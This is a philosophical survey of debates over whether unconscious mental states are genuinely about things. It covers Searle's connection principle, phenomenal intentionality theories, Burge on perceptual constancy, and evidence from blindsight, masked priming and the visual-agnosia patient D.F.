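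Searle's clearest example is a reflex. When a person's head moves, their eyes turn in the opposite direction by the same amount, which keeps the image on the retina steady. Physiologists know that fluid moving in the inner ear triggers signals that pass through the brain stem and cerebellum to the eye muscles. The reflex is flexible and can even learn, since it adjusts when someone puts on magnifying spectacles. Even so, Searle thinks that once we know the mechanism, and know that the reflex improves vision, saying that the person is unconsciously following a rule about how to move their eyes adds nothing to the explanation.

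Searle extends this view to cases in which nobody knows the mechanism. In the Ponzo illusion, two horizontal lines of equal length lie between two lines that converge towards the top, and the upper horizontal line looks longer. A standard explanation is that the visual system infers from the converging lines that the upper line is farther away, and from its distance that it must be longer. Searle would say only that some unknown neural mechanism makes people consciously see the upper line as farther away and longer. On his view, the mechanism produces a state with content but has no content itself.

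Searle takes the same view of universal grammar, the set of principles that Noam Chomsky thinks all children bring to learning a language. He agrees that children have an innate device that allows them to learn some possible languages and not others, but he denies that the device contains rules. People can see blue and can't see infrared, but nobody concludes that they are unconsciously obeying a rule against seeing infrared. The rules of a particular language such as English are different, because speakers can become conscious of many of them.

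The comparison with infrared is not entirely fair to linguists. Explaining a limit on which colours people can see does not require much internal structure, whereas linguists posit rules to explain detailed patterns in how speakers judge and understand sentences. Searle could reply that a mechanism might produce any pattern without representing it, and he cites some neural network models to show how. But he claims that explanations by deep unconscious rules are incoherent as well as unnecessary, and he needs the connection principle to show that they are incoherent.

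### How could an unconscious state be "potentially conscious"?

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), argue that Searle never gives the principle a meaning on which it is both plausible and a threat to cognitive science. Their example is a linguist who says that everyone learning English unconsciously accepts that noun phrases are "bounding nodes", a technical claim about what limits the movement of words within a sentence. There are several things Searle might mean that this linguist could happily accept:

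- A creature that can never be conscious has no intentional states. The linguist is talking about people, who are often conscious.
- It is conceivable that the unconscious state should have been conscious. The linguist has no reason to deny this, or even to deny that someone could invent a pill that made the rules of grammar open to introspection. Such a pill would put many linguists out of work without refuting their theories.
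- Some other state with the same content could be conscious. Linguists have conscious thoughts about bounding nodes all the time.

For his view to pose a problem, Searle has to claim that each particular unconscious state could itself have been conscious under the laws of nature. Fodor and Lepore see no reason to believe this. A state is a belief rather than a doubt partly because of what it does, and a doubt that it will rain could not have been a belief that it will rain. Consciousness also affects what a state does. So if an unconscious state had been conscious, it might have been a different kind of state, and therefore not the same state.

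Fodor and Lepore illustrate this with the experience of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People's wrong guesses tend to have the same first letter, stress and number of syllables as the word they are looking for. On one theory, each word a person knows has a mental representation with its own level of activity, and the word comes to mind when that activity passes a threshold. Just below the threshold, the representation influences guesses, but its effects are very different from those it has above the threshold. Perhaps, then, the event of almost remembering the word could not have been the event of remembering it. Fodor and Lepore do not claim to know whether this is so, but they argue that even one such case would make Searle's principle false, whether or not intentionality has anything to do with consciousness.

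Searle replied in *The connection principle and the ontology of the unconscious* (1994). In passages that González-Castán (1999) quotes in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, Searle says there is no mystery about what "potentially" means, and again uses the example of poison. Calling a brain state potentially conscious means that it has a structure that enables it to cause conscious thoughts. He holds that talk of unconscious mental states is only talk of what the brain has the power to cause, and that people are wrong to imagine conscious and unconscious mental states as two types of object.

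This answers the objection about identity, since a cause need not be the same state as its effect, but it doesn't settle which powers count. Searle wants to include a repressed desire that may never become conscious, and exclude a rule of grammar that would become conscious only if someone took the pill. He would presumably say that the pill gives the brain a new power, while repression obstructs one it already has, but it is not obvious how to tell these apart. Kriegel suggests that a state is potentially conscious if the actual laws of psychology allow it to be. That helps only if we know whether those laws prevent rules of grammar from becoming conscious.

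D.F. presents the same difficulty. Searle says that in blindsight, where people with brain damage respond to things they say they cannot see, something is blocking a state that could otherwise be conscious. One could say this about the state in D.F.'s dorsal stream that registers a block's width. But if healthy people experience width through the ventral stream, the corresponding dorsal state may never become conscious in anyone, in which case Searle would have to deny that it represents width.

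González-Castán thinks Searle's answer also weakens his claim that unconscious beliefs are literally mental. A seed is not an unconscious tree just because it can produce a tree. If the sleeping person has only a neural structure that can produce a conscious thought, it is unclear why that structure already counts as a belief with an aspectual shape. Schröder, in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, similarly objects that potential consciousness does not preserve a state's aspectual shape the way actual consciousness does.

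### Other kinds of aboutness

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Davies replied in 1995 that Searle might be right about one kind of intentionality, but that cognitive scientists also rely on other kinds that do not depend on consciousness. If so, Searle is wrong to assume that whatever lacks the intentionality of a conscious thought has only the as-if kind. The state that guides D.F.'s hand could be about width in a sense in which no lawn is about water. Someone who holds the separation view can agree that the hand and the lawn differ in an important way, but will not call this a difference in aboutness.

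Robert Van Gulick's *Why the connection argument doesn't work* (1995) objects to Searle's use of aspectual shape. The encyclopedia summarises the objection as a dilemma in which Searle's notion already includes consciousness, and without that element his argument that only consciousness can explain aspectual shape fails. It is reasonable to suspect that the notion includes consciousness, because Searle requires the shape to matter from the person's own point of view. A less demanding notion might require only that a system can represent one thing in two ways with different effects. An astronomer's database could do that by keeping separate records for Hesperus and Phosphorus. Searle would ask what makes either record about Venus, apart from the astronomers who use it. That is a fair question, but it concerns where content comes from in general, and aspectual shape does not help to answer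 it.

### Conflict or agreement with cognitive science

Searle says that as-if intentionality explains nothing, because a state that isn't real can't cause anything. Kriegel describes a way to resist this. A fish detects an approaching whale and flees. There may be no fact about whether its brain state concerns a whale or undetached whale parts, so the state may have no aspectual shape and no real intentionality. Still, the information it carries may explain why the fish fled. Someone who says this rejects step 1 of Searle's argument, at least for states like the fish's, but keeps the scientific explanation.

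Mendelovici and Bourget also keep the explanations, and can claim to agree with cognitive science because they take its representations to be only tracking and functional roles. Searle had some grounds for understanding the scientists differently. He quotes the psychologist Irvin Rock, who described perception as relying on "thoughtlike mental processes" such as inference. He also says that Chomsky agreed with him that rules of grammar must be more than a description of how speakers behave.

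Searle considers the suggestion that scientists could replace the word "mental" with "functional" and carry on as before. He thinks this would change more than the wording, because it would remove a supposed mental cause and leave only a physical one. He also holds that functions depend on people's interests. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and we call pumping its function because we care about staying alive. Mendelovici and Bourget can reply that a state's causes and effects don't depend on anyone's interests, and that a functional role needs to include only those causes and effects.

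Searle is less strict than Mendelovici about ordinary beliefs, since he thinks a sleeping person's belief about Denver has intentionality and she thinks it does not. He is stricter about scientific claims that unconscious processes represent things. When a vision scientist says that the visual system represents distance, Searle would allow this only as a figure of speech, whereas Mendelovici and Bourget can accept it as literally true.

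## How phenomenal intentionality theorists can keep unconscious content

Philosophers who ground intentionality in consciousness don't have to follow Searle and Mendelovici in denying intentionality to most of the unconscious states that cognitive science posits. Inflationists can say that the state guiding D.F.'s hand is conscious after all, and derivativists can say that it gets its content from conscious states.

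Bourget (2010), in *Consciousness is underived intentionality*, argues that conscious states are identical to underived intentional states. A state's intentionality is derived if the state can have it only with the help of other intentional states, as with a sentence. If Bourget is right, the state in D.F.'s dorsal stream must be conscious, have derived content, or lack intentionality. He gives some support to each possibility and doesn't choose among them.

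### Experiences that go unnoticed

Having an experience is different from knowing that one has it. Bourget says that mice probably have experiences, but that it is doubtful they can introspect them. Humans might likewise have some experiences that they can't introspect. People can observe experiences only by introspection, so the fact that they have never observed one they couldn't introspect is not evidence that none exist.

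Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, uses a thought experiment to explain how such states could belong to a person. Suppose surgeons connect your brain to that of a woman called Penelope, so that her beliefs and desires sometimes cause you to act, though you aren't aware of them. Then they replace half of your brain with half of hers and keep the connections. Her conscious thoughts now occur in your head and help to explain what you do, but you still aren't aware of them. Pitt thinks that, in a sense, they are your thoughts, and that parts of a normal brain might produce such thoughts too.

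If D.F.'s dorsal stream were like Penelope, it would contain a state about width, but D.F. herself might not be representing the width. Mendelovici and Bourget say that whether hidden experiences belong to the person or to some other subject depends partly on what a subject of experience is. They think inflationists can leave this question open, because the states would have intentionality either way.

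Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, proposes that the qualities people know from experience, such as the blueness of an experience of blue, can exist in the mind without being conscious. He borrows a comparison with a reel of film, which is just as colourful when the projector is off. On this view, content depends on mental qualities, and consciousness only makes people aware of them. This changes phenomenal intentionality theory considerably, because consciousness is no longer the source of intentionality.

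Charles Siewert objects that experiences of yellow and blue differ in how things look to someone, and that nothing without consciousness could differ in that way. Coleman replies that how things look to a person may involve both a quality and the person's awareness of it, in which case the quality could exist without the awareness. This seems a fair reply, but it shows only that Siewert hasn't ruled out unconscious qualities. Coleman's positive argument is that conscious thoughts often don't fully explain a person's actions and conclusions. Unconscious processes must fill the gaps, and he thinks the simplest assumption is that they are the same kind of process as the conscious ones.

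### Is there evidence for hidden experiences?

One of Pitt's two kinds of evidence concerns what people can do. People who see no colours have trouble telling red things from black ones, which suggests that the felt difference normally allows people to tell them apart. Some people with blindsight can apparently distinguish colours without reporting any experience of them, so perhaps they have an experience they don't know about. Pitt admits that information with no felt character might explain the ability equally well.

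This argument is even weaker for D.F.'s grip. If Milner and Goodale are right, the dorsal stream controls the grip in healthy people too, so D.F. never needed a conscious experience of width to open her fingers correctly. There is then no reason to posit a hidden experience to explain why she still can.

The other evidence is a puzzle about colours that look alike. In some series of colour samples, nobody can tell neighbouring samples apart, but everyone can tell the first from the last. Pitt suggests that the same could happen with experiences. Suppose you have three afterimages, *e*, *f* and *g*. You can't tell *e* from *f*, or *f* from *g*, but you can tell *e* from *g*. If *e* and *f* had the same felt colour, you should be able to tell *f* from *g* too. So *e* and *f* must have different felt colours, even though you are not conscious of any difference.

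David Chalmers and Andrew Lee have each suggested to Pitt that the difference might be conscious but too small for the person to detect. Pitt thinks this is impossible, but inflationists could welcome the suggestion, because the person would still feel a difference that they cannot report. A more serious problem is that *f* might not keep the same felt colour. It could look like *e* when compared with *e*, and like *g* when compared with *g*. Pitt accepts that its conscious appearance may change and concludes that at least one appearance misrepresents the colour that *f* really has. But one could say instead that the experience itself changed, and then nothing would be hidden. Pitt also concedes that only psychologists can find out whether such series of experiences ever occur. Even if they do, they would show only a small unnoticed difference between two experiences, which is much less than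 a whole unnoticed experience of the width of a block.

Bourget thinks that only a theory of consciousness could settle the matter. Researchers would have to develop the theory from states that people can introspect and then see what it implies about states that they can't. It might imply that the brain states we call unconscious are no more conscious than thermostats, or that people have far more experiences than anyone suspected. He recommends suspending judgement until such a theory is well confirmed.

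Mendelovici and Bourget later objected that cognitive science posits too many kinds of unconscious state, with too many contents that people can't introspect, for all of them to be experiences. They find hidden experience plausible in a few cases, such as blindsight. An unnoticed experience of width is easy to imagine because people have ordinary experiences of width, but it is hard to say what it would be like to experience a phrase as a "bounding node", and linguists attribute this sort of content to everyone who understands English. In the 2010 article, Bourget had remarked that hidden experiences are not much harder to believe in than the fact that the brain produces consciousness. That may be true, but everyone already has to accept that fact, and hidden experiences would be a further assumption.

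Inflationists also need the hidden experiences to have the contents that scientists attribute to unconscious states, and nobody has a way to check whether they do. Scientists decide what an unconscious state represents by studying what it tracks and what it does. According to phenomenal intentionality theory, however, an experience's content depends on what the experience is like, and Mendelovici and Bourget's argument about colour is supposed to show that this content can differ from what the experience tracks. A state in early vision could therefore have a felt character and still not represent what scientists say it does.

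### Content derived from conscious states

According to Kriegel's *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, the general idea behind derivativism is that intentionality first appears in the world with a certain kind of phenomenal character, and other things can then acquire intentionality. Tracking theorists say something similar about words and pictures, but they think the original source of intentionality is tracking.

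Bourget uses a thought experiment to argue that this idea applies to subpersonal states. In it, someone removes a mouse's early visual system, including its eyes, and keeps it working on its own. Bourget thinks it would probably be wrong to say that this system had intentional states. It would seem further from having them than a digital camera does. He concludes that early visual states can be intentional only because of their relations to other intentional states, so any intentionality they have is derived.

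Many people will agree about the isolated system, but their reaction has another explanation. The removed cells might respond to edges as before, and so still score well on the measures of sensitivity, specificity and invariance that Pohl and colleagues describe. But nothing would use their responses any more, and a functional role theorist would expect that to matter whether or not the rest of the mouse was conscious. We could test the two explanations by imagining that the system is still connected to enough of the mouse's brain and muscles to steer the mouse around obstacles, but that none of this is conscious. If it then seems more natural to say that the system represents the obstacles, the isolated system lacked a use for its responses rather than a connection to consciousness.

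The argument also assumes that the isolated system has no hidden experiences. Bourget thinks a being could exist for a split second with an experience of white and no other intentional state, and that this experience would have content. If the mouse's visual system contained such an experience, the experience would keep its content after the removal, even if this seemed unlikely to an observer.

Derivativists also have to explain how an unconscious state gets its particular content. Bourget lists four ways in which mental states might derive content:

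- A child who has barely learned the word "barrister" can have beliefs about barristers because other people know what the word means.
- A complex state can get its content from the states that make it up, as when someone sees red while believing that it is raining.
- A sleeping person's belief can get its content from the conscious thoughts it can produce, as Searle held.
- A thought about water can be about H₂O because H₂O fits the description under which the person thinks of water.

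None of these obviously applies to D.F.'s grip. The third might work for the parts of early vision that help produce conscious experiences, but the state that sets how far apart she holds her fingers may never produce one.

Terence Horgan and George Graham discuss a more general proposal, which Pitt summarises. On this proposal, conscious states have fixed contents and serve as "anchor points" for interpreting their whole network of states. An unconscious state has the content assigned to it by the one interpretation that makes sense of the network's causal connections. This would exclude some of the swapped interpretations that cause trouble for functional role theories, because the contents of conscious states could not change. But Horgan and Graham recognise that more than one interpretation may be suitable. The problem would presumably be worst for states with few connections to consciousness,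 including many that cognitive science posits.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kriegel proposes that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational, knows every fact about the world except the facts about derived content, and doesn't have to exist. Unconscious content derives from the conscious thoughts such an interpreter would have. Mendelovici and Bourget expect that these ascriptions would largely agree with those of cognitive scientists, since similar considerations would guide both. Pitt objects that different possible interpreters might ascribe different, perhaps even inconsistent, contents to the same state. Kriegel could answer that the facts about what the state tracks and does would lead every ideal interpreter to ascribe the same content. But then those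 facts seem to settle the content by themselves, and it is unclear why the interpreter has to be conscious.

Pitt rejects derived content. He argues that if intentionality consists in phenomenal character, a state without phenomenal character cannot get intentionality from its relations to other things, just as treating something as if it were in pain does not put it in pain. Coleman objects similarly to the idea that unconscious states have content because they are disposed to produce conscious thoughts. He compares this to saying that an unlit bomb is already exploding. *Unconscious Content* (Vitasovic 2017) argues that philosophers who appeal to derivation have abandoned the phenomenal intentionality programme.

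These objections are decisive only if all intentionality has to be phenomenal. The moderate thesis denies this, so its defenders can accept derived content without giving up the theory in its usual form. Pitt accepts the consequence that words have no meaning either, and that only people's experiences of words do. Most people will find this harder to believe than derived content. Still, words differ from brain states in an important way, because people use words to express their thoughts. Nobody uses the state in D.F.'s dorsal stream to express anything, and she doesn't know it is there.

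### Comparing the three responses

According to Mendelovici and Bourget, the main reason to accept derived content is to agree with what they call the standard view of unconscious states in cognitive science. Mendelovici thinks derivativism fits this view less well than the separation view does. She is right about how scientists decide what a state represents, since their methods don't require them to know whether its content comes from a conscious state.

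But some scientists also seem to think that unconscious and conscious processes have the same kind of content, which is incompatible with the separation view. Irvin Rock's description of perception as "thoughtlike" suggests this. Derivativists can at least say that both kinds of process are really about things, but this is a small advantage, since the scientists in Favela and Machery's survey were mostly undecided about aboutness. Mendelovici's claim therefore gives the separation view only a little support, because an experimenter could accept either philosophical theory without changing any experiments. Inflationism fits scientists' views worst, since they do not normally think that the states they call unconscious have a felt character.

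Inflationism also posits the most. It requires a very large number of experiences that nobody has noticed or, in Coleman's version, a large number of unconscious qualities and an account of how people become aware of some of them. Derivativism requires only a relation between conscious and unconscious states, although nobody has said clearly what that relation is for a state like the one that guides D.F.'s hand. The separation view posits nothing beyond tracking and functional role, but its defenders must explain how processes that are not about anything can lead from one conscious thought to another that follows from it. Pitt, who takes this option seriously as an alternative to hidden experience, compares such processes to software that adds colour to a black-and-white photograph by working on a code that contains no pictures, yet still produces the right picture.

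The three responses also differ about systems that have no conscious states. On the separation view, such a system can contain representations in the scientific sense, but none of them is about anything. Inflationists can agree that the system has no intentionality, but they will find such systems harder to identify, because they think a state can be conscious even if the system's behaviour and reports don't reveal it.

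For derivativists, whether a system that was never conscious can have contentful states depends on where the content comes from. Kriegel's ideal interpreter could ascribe contents to such a system's states, even in a world without any conscious beings. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that, if phenomenal intentionality is the source of all intentionality, there would apparently be none without it. If content has to come from the system's own conscious states, then a creature that is never conscious has none, even if its dorsal stream is exactly like D.F.'s. Pitt uses a similar pair of creatures against Galen Strawson, who once held that unconscious states can be intentional, but only in creatures capable of consciousness. Pitt asks why identical states should have content in one creature and not in the other. A derivativist can reply that relations to other things often make this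 kind of difference. For example, whether marks in the sand are a word can depend on whether a person or the wind made them. But D.F. and the unconscious creature would open their fingers to the same width, so the derived content would not help to explain D.F.'s grip.

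## The case that unconscious representations have intentionality in the full sense

Some philosophers think that the state guiding D.F.'s hand is about the block's width in the same sense that a conscious experience of it is, and would be even in a creature that was never conscious. Tyler Burge defends unconscious representation in detail, based on how perceptual psychologists explain vision. Others rely on experiments with people who respond to things they say they can't see.

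### Accuracy and perceptual constancy

Burge sets out his view in *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*, a 2014 interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez. He counts a state as representational if it functions to be about something and is accurate or inaccurate. Beliefs and perceptions meet this condition, but tickles don't. Psychologists who study vision want to know how people see things as they are and when they fall into illusions. Burge argues that their most basic explanations therefore mention states with accuracy conditions, and that much of the processing involved is unconscious.

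Many philosophers have tried to define representation in terms of information or biological function, to make the notion acceptable to science. Burge thinks this is unnecessary, because vision science is already rigorous and successful. He also doubts that the definitions could work. An explanation by biological function concerns what a state helps an animal to do, whereas the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done".

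Burge explains in *Reply to Block* (2014) that perceptual states can be accurate or inaccurate because they involve constancy, the capacity to represent something as having the same property even though its effects on the sense organs vary widely. The earliest states in the visual system lack this capacity, so although they correlate with features of the environment and have the function of doing so, they are neither accurate nor inaccurate.

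Take size. A block of width $w$ at distance $d$ takes up a visual angle of

$$\theta = 2\arctan\left(\frac{w}{2d}\right).$$

A block 5 centimetres wide at a distance of 50 centimetres takes up about 5.7 degrees of the visual field, and so does a block 10 centimetres wide at a distance of a metre. A state that depended only on the angle would be the same for both blocks, and would change whenever either block moved closer or farther away. To respond to the width itself, the visual system also has to use cues to distance, such as how far the two eyes turn inwards.

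Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, explain how Burge thinks vision represents a constant shape from changing retinal images. When you walk around a square table, the image on your retina keeps changing. A table that kept changing shape could produce the same series of images, but such tables are rare, and the visual system discounts unlikely causes. Burge calls the regularities in how it does this "formation principles". He doesn't think anyone follows them as rules, even unconsciously, so he avoids Searle's objection to deep unconscious rules.

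Adams and Maher doubt that constancy is enough for representation. Burge denies that a simple sensory response is a representation, but a constancy mechanism also just produces certain responses to certain causes. The causes are farther away and the mechanism is more complicated, but it is not obvious why either difference should make the response capable of being accurate or inaccurate. Someone who holds the separation view could raise the same objection and add that constancy is a particularly good form of tracking. Burge's best answer is probably that psychologists can't explain illusions without the notion of a mistake. But this shows at most that unconscious states have accuracy conditions, and Mendelovici and Bourget would still ask whether having accuracy conditions amounts to the aboutness of a conscious thought.

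Burge rejects the picture of conscious thought behind that question. He holds that the felt qualities of experience represent nothing in themselves, and compares them to meaningless sounds that gain meaning when people use them to represent something. On his view, you and I could both see a fire engine as red even if our experiences felt different, because what colour we see it as depends on how our states relate to the environment. If he is right, the mismatch argument fails, because the vivid, warm quality that Mendelovici and Bourget call redness would be part of how we represent the fire engine's colour, not the colour we represent. They would reply that the quality seems to be on the surface of the fire engine, and much of the disagreement depends on how much we trust that impression.

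Burge also has a way to make contents determinate without consciousness. Animals ate, mated and found their way around before any of them could represent anything, and biologists explain these activities in terms of bodies, not collections of undetached rabbit parts. Burge thinks that perceptual contents mostly concern the kinds of thing that figure in such explanations. The constraint is reasonable, but an animal that eats a rabbit also eats its parts, so one might ask why the first description is the right one. Burge says that the constraint excludes only broad categories, and that what an animal can discriminate has to settle the details.

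### Experiments on seeing without awareness

This defence is of little use for unconscious states unless constancy also occurs outside conscious vision. D.F.'s grip suggests that it does, provided that her fingers open to suit the real width of a block at different distances. In another well-known test, she turned a card correctly when she posted it through a slot that the experimenters could tilt, but did badly when she only had to hold the card at the same angle as the slot.

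A masked priming experiment tests constancy more directly. The experimenter flashes one image, the prime, and quickly follows it with another, the mask, which can make the prime invisible. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, Ian Phillips and Block disagree about what such methods show. Phillips discusses a 2014 study by Norman, Akins and Kentridge in which people had to identify the colour of the mask. The lighting in the display changed between prime and mask, so the prime could match the mask in surface colour or in the wavelengths of light it reflected, but not both. People responded about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched, even when they could not detect the prime. Their visual systems had apparently worked out the colour of a surface they never consciously saw.

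If occasional glimpses of the prime produce the whole priming effect, people who are better at identifying primes should show more priming. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* describes a study by Markus Kiefer that tested this prediction for priming by the meanings of masked words. People who were better at identifying the words showed less priming.

Phillips accepts that the colour experiment is arguably good evidence of unconscious representation of objective colours, but he denies that it shows unconscious perception. Burge requires a perception to belong to the individual, which typically means that the individual can use it to control what they do as a whole. The prime may have only prepared the visual system to process the same colour again. Similarly, the state that guides D.F.'s grip may belong only to the system that controls her hand. But the separation view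 also covers such states, so it is false if one of them represents a colour or a width in the full sense, whether or not the person perceives anything.

Ned Block prefers a method in which a rapidly changing coloured pattern shown to one eye can hide a picture shown to the other for many seconds. Liad Mudrik and colleagues used this method to hide pictures that slowly increased in contrast. Some showed ordinary scenes, such as a basketball game, and others showed the same scenes with an odd object, such as a watermelon in place of the ball. The odd pictures became visible sooner, which suggests that the visual system had related the object to its surroundings before the person saw either. The odd pictures had no advantage in a control condition, where both eyes saw the pictures blended with the pattern. Phillips replies that odd pictures may just be easier to notice, and cites work by Timo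 Stein and colleagues to argue that the control is not a fair comparison.

Block concludes that conscious and unconscious seeing are two varieties of one natural kind, though some of his own evidence shows that they also differ. Candace Raio and colleagues paired a picture of a face with an electric shock and measured people's fear by how well their skin conducted electricity. When the faces were invisible, the fear response developed quickly and soon faded. When people consciously saw the faces, they also suppressed their response to a second face that did not predict a shock. The philosopher Henry Taylor argues that, on the dominant account of natural kinds in the philosophy of science, there may be no fact about whether supposed cases of unconscious perception are perception.

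### Is blindsight unconscious?

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that one of them, DB, could still point accurately to lights there and tell an X from an O. In some tests, another patient, GY, was almost always right about which way something was moving.

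Burge says that blindsight involves constancies of motion, location and size. But Phillips, in his debate with Block, points out that Lawrence Weiskrantz, who had studied the blindsight patient DB for decades, wrote in 2002 that he knew of no study of blindsight that had tested any visual constancy. A later experiment found that DB matched colours only by wavelength. Burge's own test for perception is constancy, so some of what these patients do may involve sensory responses and not perception.

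Phillips's *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* also argues that the patients are conscious of what they respond to, but are reluctant to report seeing anything because their experiences are poor and unlike normal vision. Phillips relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell stimuli apart from how willing they are to say they detected one.

An example shows how far these can differ. Suppose that a stimulus produces an inner response of varying strength, and that random activity produces some response even when nothing is there. The two sets of responses are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are two standard deviations apart. This distance, $d'$, measures sensitivity. Now suppose that a cautious patient reports a stimulus only when the response is at least four standard deviations above the average for no stimulus.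 Writing $\Phi(x)$ for the proportion of a standard normal distribution below $x$, we get

$$P(\text{report}) = 1-\Phi(4-2) \approx 0.02.$$

The patient reports only about 2% of the stimuli. But if the experimenter presents a stimulus in one of two intervals and asks which it was, the patient can simply choose the interval with the stronger response. The chance of being right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92.$$

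A patient can deny seeing almost every stimulus and still do very well when forced to choose. This doesn't establish that the patient is conscious of the stimuli, but it makes a denial weak evidence that the patient isn't.

Some patients report more when the question changes. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) studied a patient, GR, who at first showed the usual signs of blindsight, but they concluded from a further experiment that her vision was conscious but degraded. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose from several levels of clarity instead of answering "seen" or "not seen". *The nature of blindsight* adds that some patients do better when they are asked whether they are "aware" of something than when they are asked whether they "see" it.

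Michel and Lau reply to Phillips in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* They accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, but argue that this awareness often has too little content to explain what the patients can do. For example, being aware that something happened is not enough to judge which way a line was slanting. Phillips cites a study of a patient called SL, *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016), as evidence that awareness goes along with performance. But SL performed at chance in four of five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time.

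Michel and Lau's best evidence comes from GY. Navindra Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli in his good field so that he discriminated stimuli equally well in both fields. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field. Yet he was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field, so he was not simply more timid there. His bets also predicted which answers were right less accurately in the blind field. Phillips responds that GY might use different standards for the two fields because the experiences differ in kind. This is possible, but it assumes a difference between the experiences that GY does not report in order to explain why he reports only one of them.

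The two sides also disagree about what a standard for reporting is. Michel and Lau point out that cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, and people don't then have faint experiences of elephants. So there may be a threshold for having an experience as well as one for reporting it. Signal detection theory alone does not distinguish the two, so the calculation above would be the same if the patient had no experience on the other 98% of trials.

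Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that we should assume perception is conscious until we have good evidence that it isn't. He discusses an experiment by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau in which people could bet successfully on their answers about masked images as soon as they could discriminate the images at all. This result is a reason for caution about attributing unconscious perception to ordinary viewers, but it is less relevant to GY, whose bets did not match the accuracy of his answers.

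Phillips's account of blindsight concerns voluntary judgements, not the moment-to-moment control of movement, so this dispute mostly doesn't affect the case of D.F.'s grip. Even if he is right about GY, the state in D.F.'s dorsal stream may still be unconscious.

If all the experiments show what their defenders say, conscious and unconscious states carry much of the same information, arise through many of the same mechanisms and have some of the same effects on behaviour. Mendelovici and Bourget can accept this, because they think the aboutness of a conscious thought is a further feature beyond these. The experiments measure only information, mechanisms and effects, so they can't establish whether that feature exists.

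### Have neuroscientists begun to explain intentionality?

Mendelovici and Bourget discuss that gap in their 2023 paper *Facing up to the hard problem of intentionality*. Explaining the representations of cognitive science is one of several "easy" problems, while the hard problem is to explain the aboutness that people notice in their own thoughts. They argue that naturalistic philosophers have not shown that their ingredients are sufficient for this aboutness. Gualtiero Piccinini disagrees in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, and Mendelovici replies in the discussion beneath it.

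Piccinini doesn't treat sufficiency as a separate problem, because whatever explains intentionality must be sufficient for it. Mendelovici agrees, but replies that this doesn't establish whether a particular theory explains intentionality. A theorist who begins with unconscious states might give a complete account of how they work and then find that it explains something other than intentionality.

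Piccinini argues that neuroscientists can now observe neural representations and not just posit them. He adds that brains acquire these representations by learning from interaction with the environment, which could explain how they have content that doesn't derive from anyone's interpretation. Brains can also recombine representations and track how far the result departs from their general model of the world, which might explain how a person can deliberately imagine a winged horse without making a mistake. This last proposal improves on theories that deal only with states caused by things in front of the person. It still concerns the role that representations play, so it won't satisfy someone who doubts that any such role amounts to aboutness.

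Morgan and Piccinini (2017) concede in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality* that although brains contain representations in a clear sense, so do mindless systems such as plants. They think neuroscientists still have to find out which representations are distinctively mental. If so, even on Piccinini's approach, showing that D.F.'s dorsal stream represents width in this general sense doesn't show that it has the intentionality of a mind.

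Piccinini reasonably asks what conscious intentional states have that unconscious ones lack, other than consciousness. Mendelovici says they have an entirely different feature, the one we wonder about when we ask how we can think of things at all. A sceptic may suspect that this feature is just consciousness. Phenomenal intentionality theorists might agree, since many of them identify the two. But then they, like Piccinini, have not explained how an experience is about a cup. Piccinini adds that a full explanation of conscious intentionality would require a complete theory of consciousness, which nobody has.

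Their positions end up similar. Mendelovici suggests that everyone could accept that conscious and unconscious states each have something like representation, and that the claim that what they have is the same is substantive. That is right, but the claim that it is different is also substantive.

### The swamp duplicate and the brain in a box

Two thought experiments are supposed to show that theories like Piccinini's leave something out. Imagine that a random event in a swamp produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of you. It behaves as you do, reaching for a cup when it sees one. On Ruth Millikan's theory, roughly, a state represents whatever has to be the case for the system using that state to do what natural selection favoured the system for doing. The duplicate has no ancestors, so natural selection played no part in producing it, and on this theory its states represent nothing.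 Mendelovici and Bourget say this seems absurd, since its brain is in exactly the same states as yours.

Millikan accepts the conclusion that the duplicate has no intentional states. This is less strange than it sounds, because on the same account of functions, the duplicate's heart pumps blood but does not have the function of pumping it. She could also say that her theory is about a kind of state that evolved, and that an accidental copy need not belong to that kind, just as a liquid that looked like water would not be water if it had a different chemistry. But the duplicate would apparently have an experience of a cup, so she has to say either that this experience isn't about anything or that it doesn't occur. Burge seems to face a similar choice, at least for the duplicate's first few moments, because he thinks that perceptual states depend on the individual's or its ancestors' earlier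 interactions with the environment.

A theorist could avoid this problem by defining tracking without reference to history, since the duplicate's states respond to cups as soon as it looks at one. So Mendelovici and Bourget imagine that a duplicate of your brain appears by chance in space, in a box that keeps it alive. It has no senses and no contact with anything outside the box, so it seems to track nothing. But it would probably begin with many of the same thoughts and experiences as you.

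A tracking theorist might answer that the brain's states would respond to cups if someone connected it to eyes. But someone could also connect it so that the same states responded to spoons, and without a history it is hard to say which connection is correct. A functional role theorist has a better answer, because the states in the box still have their usual relations to one another. But this theory must then deal with the swapping argument.

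These examples are most persuasive about conscious states. Suppose the brain in the box is a duplicate of D.F.'s and contains the pattern of dorsal activity that would normally set the width of her grip. It is much less obvious that this pattern is about the width of a block when there is no block, eye or hand. Phenomenal intentionality theorists can explain why the pattern seems different from a conscious experience, since on their view only the experience has its content intrinsically. But functional role theorists can explain it too. A conscious experience has many effects on other brain states, and most of these effects would remain in the box, whereas the dorsal state's main role is to control a hand, which the brain in the box lacks.

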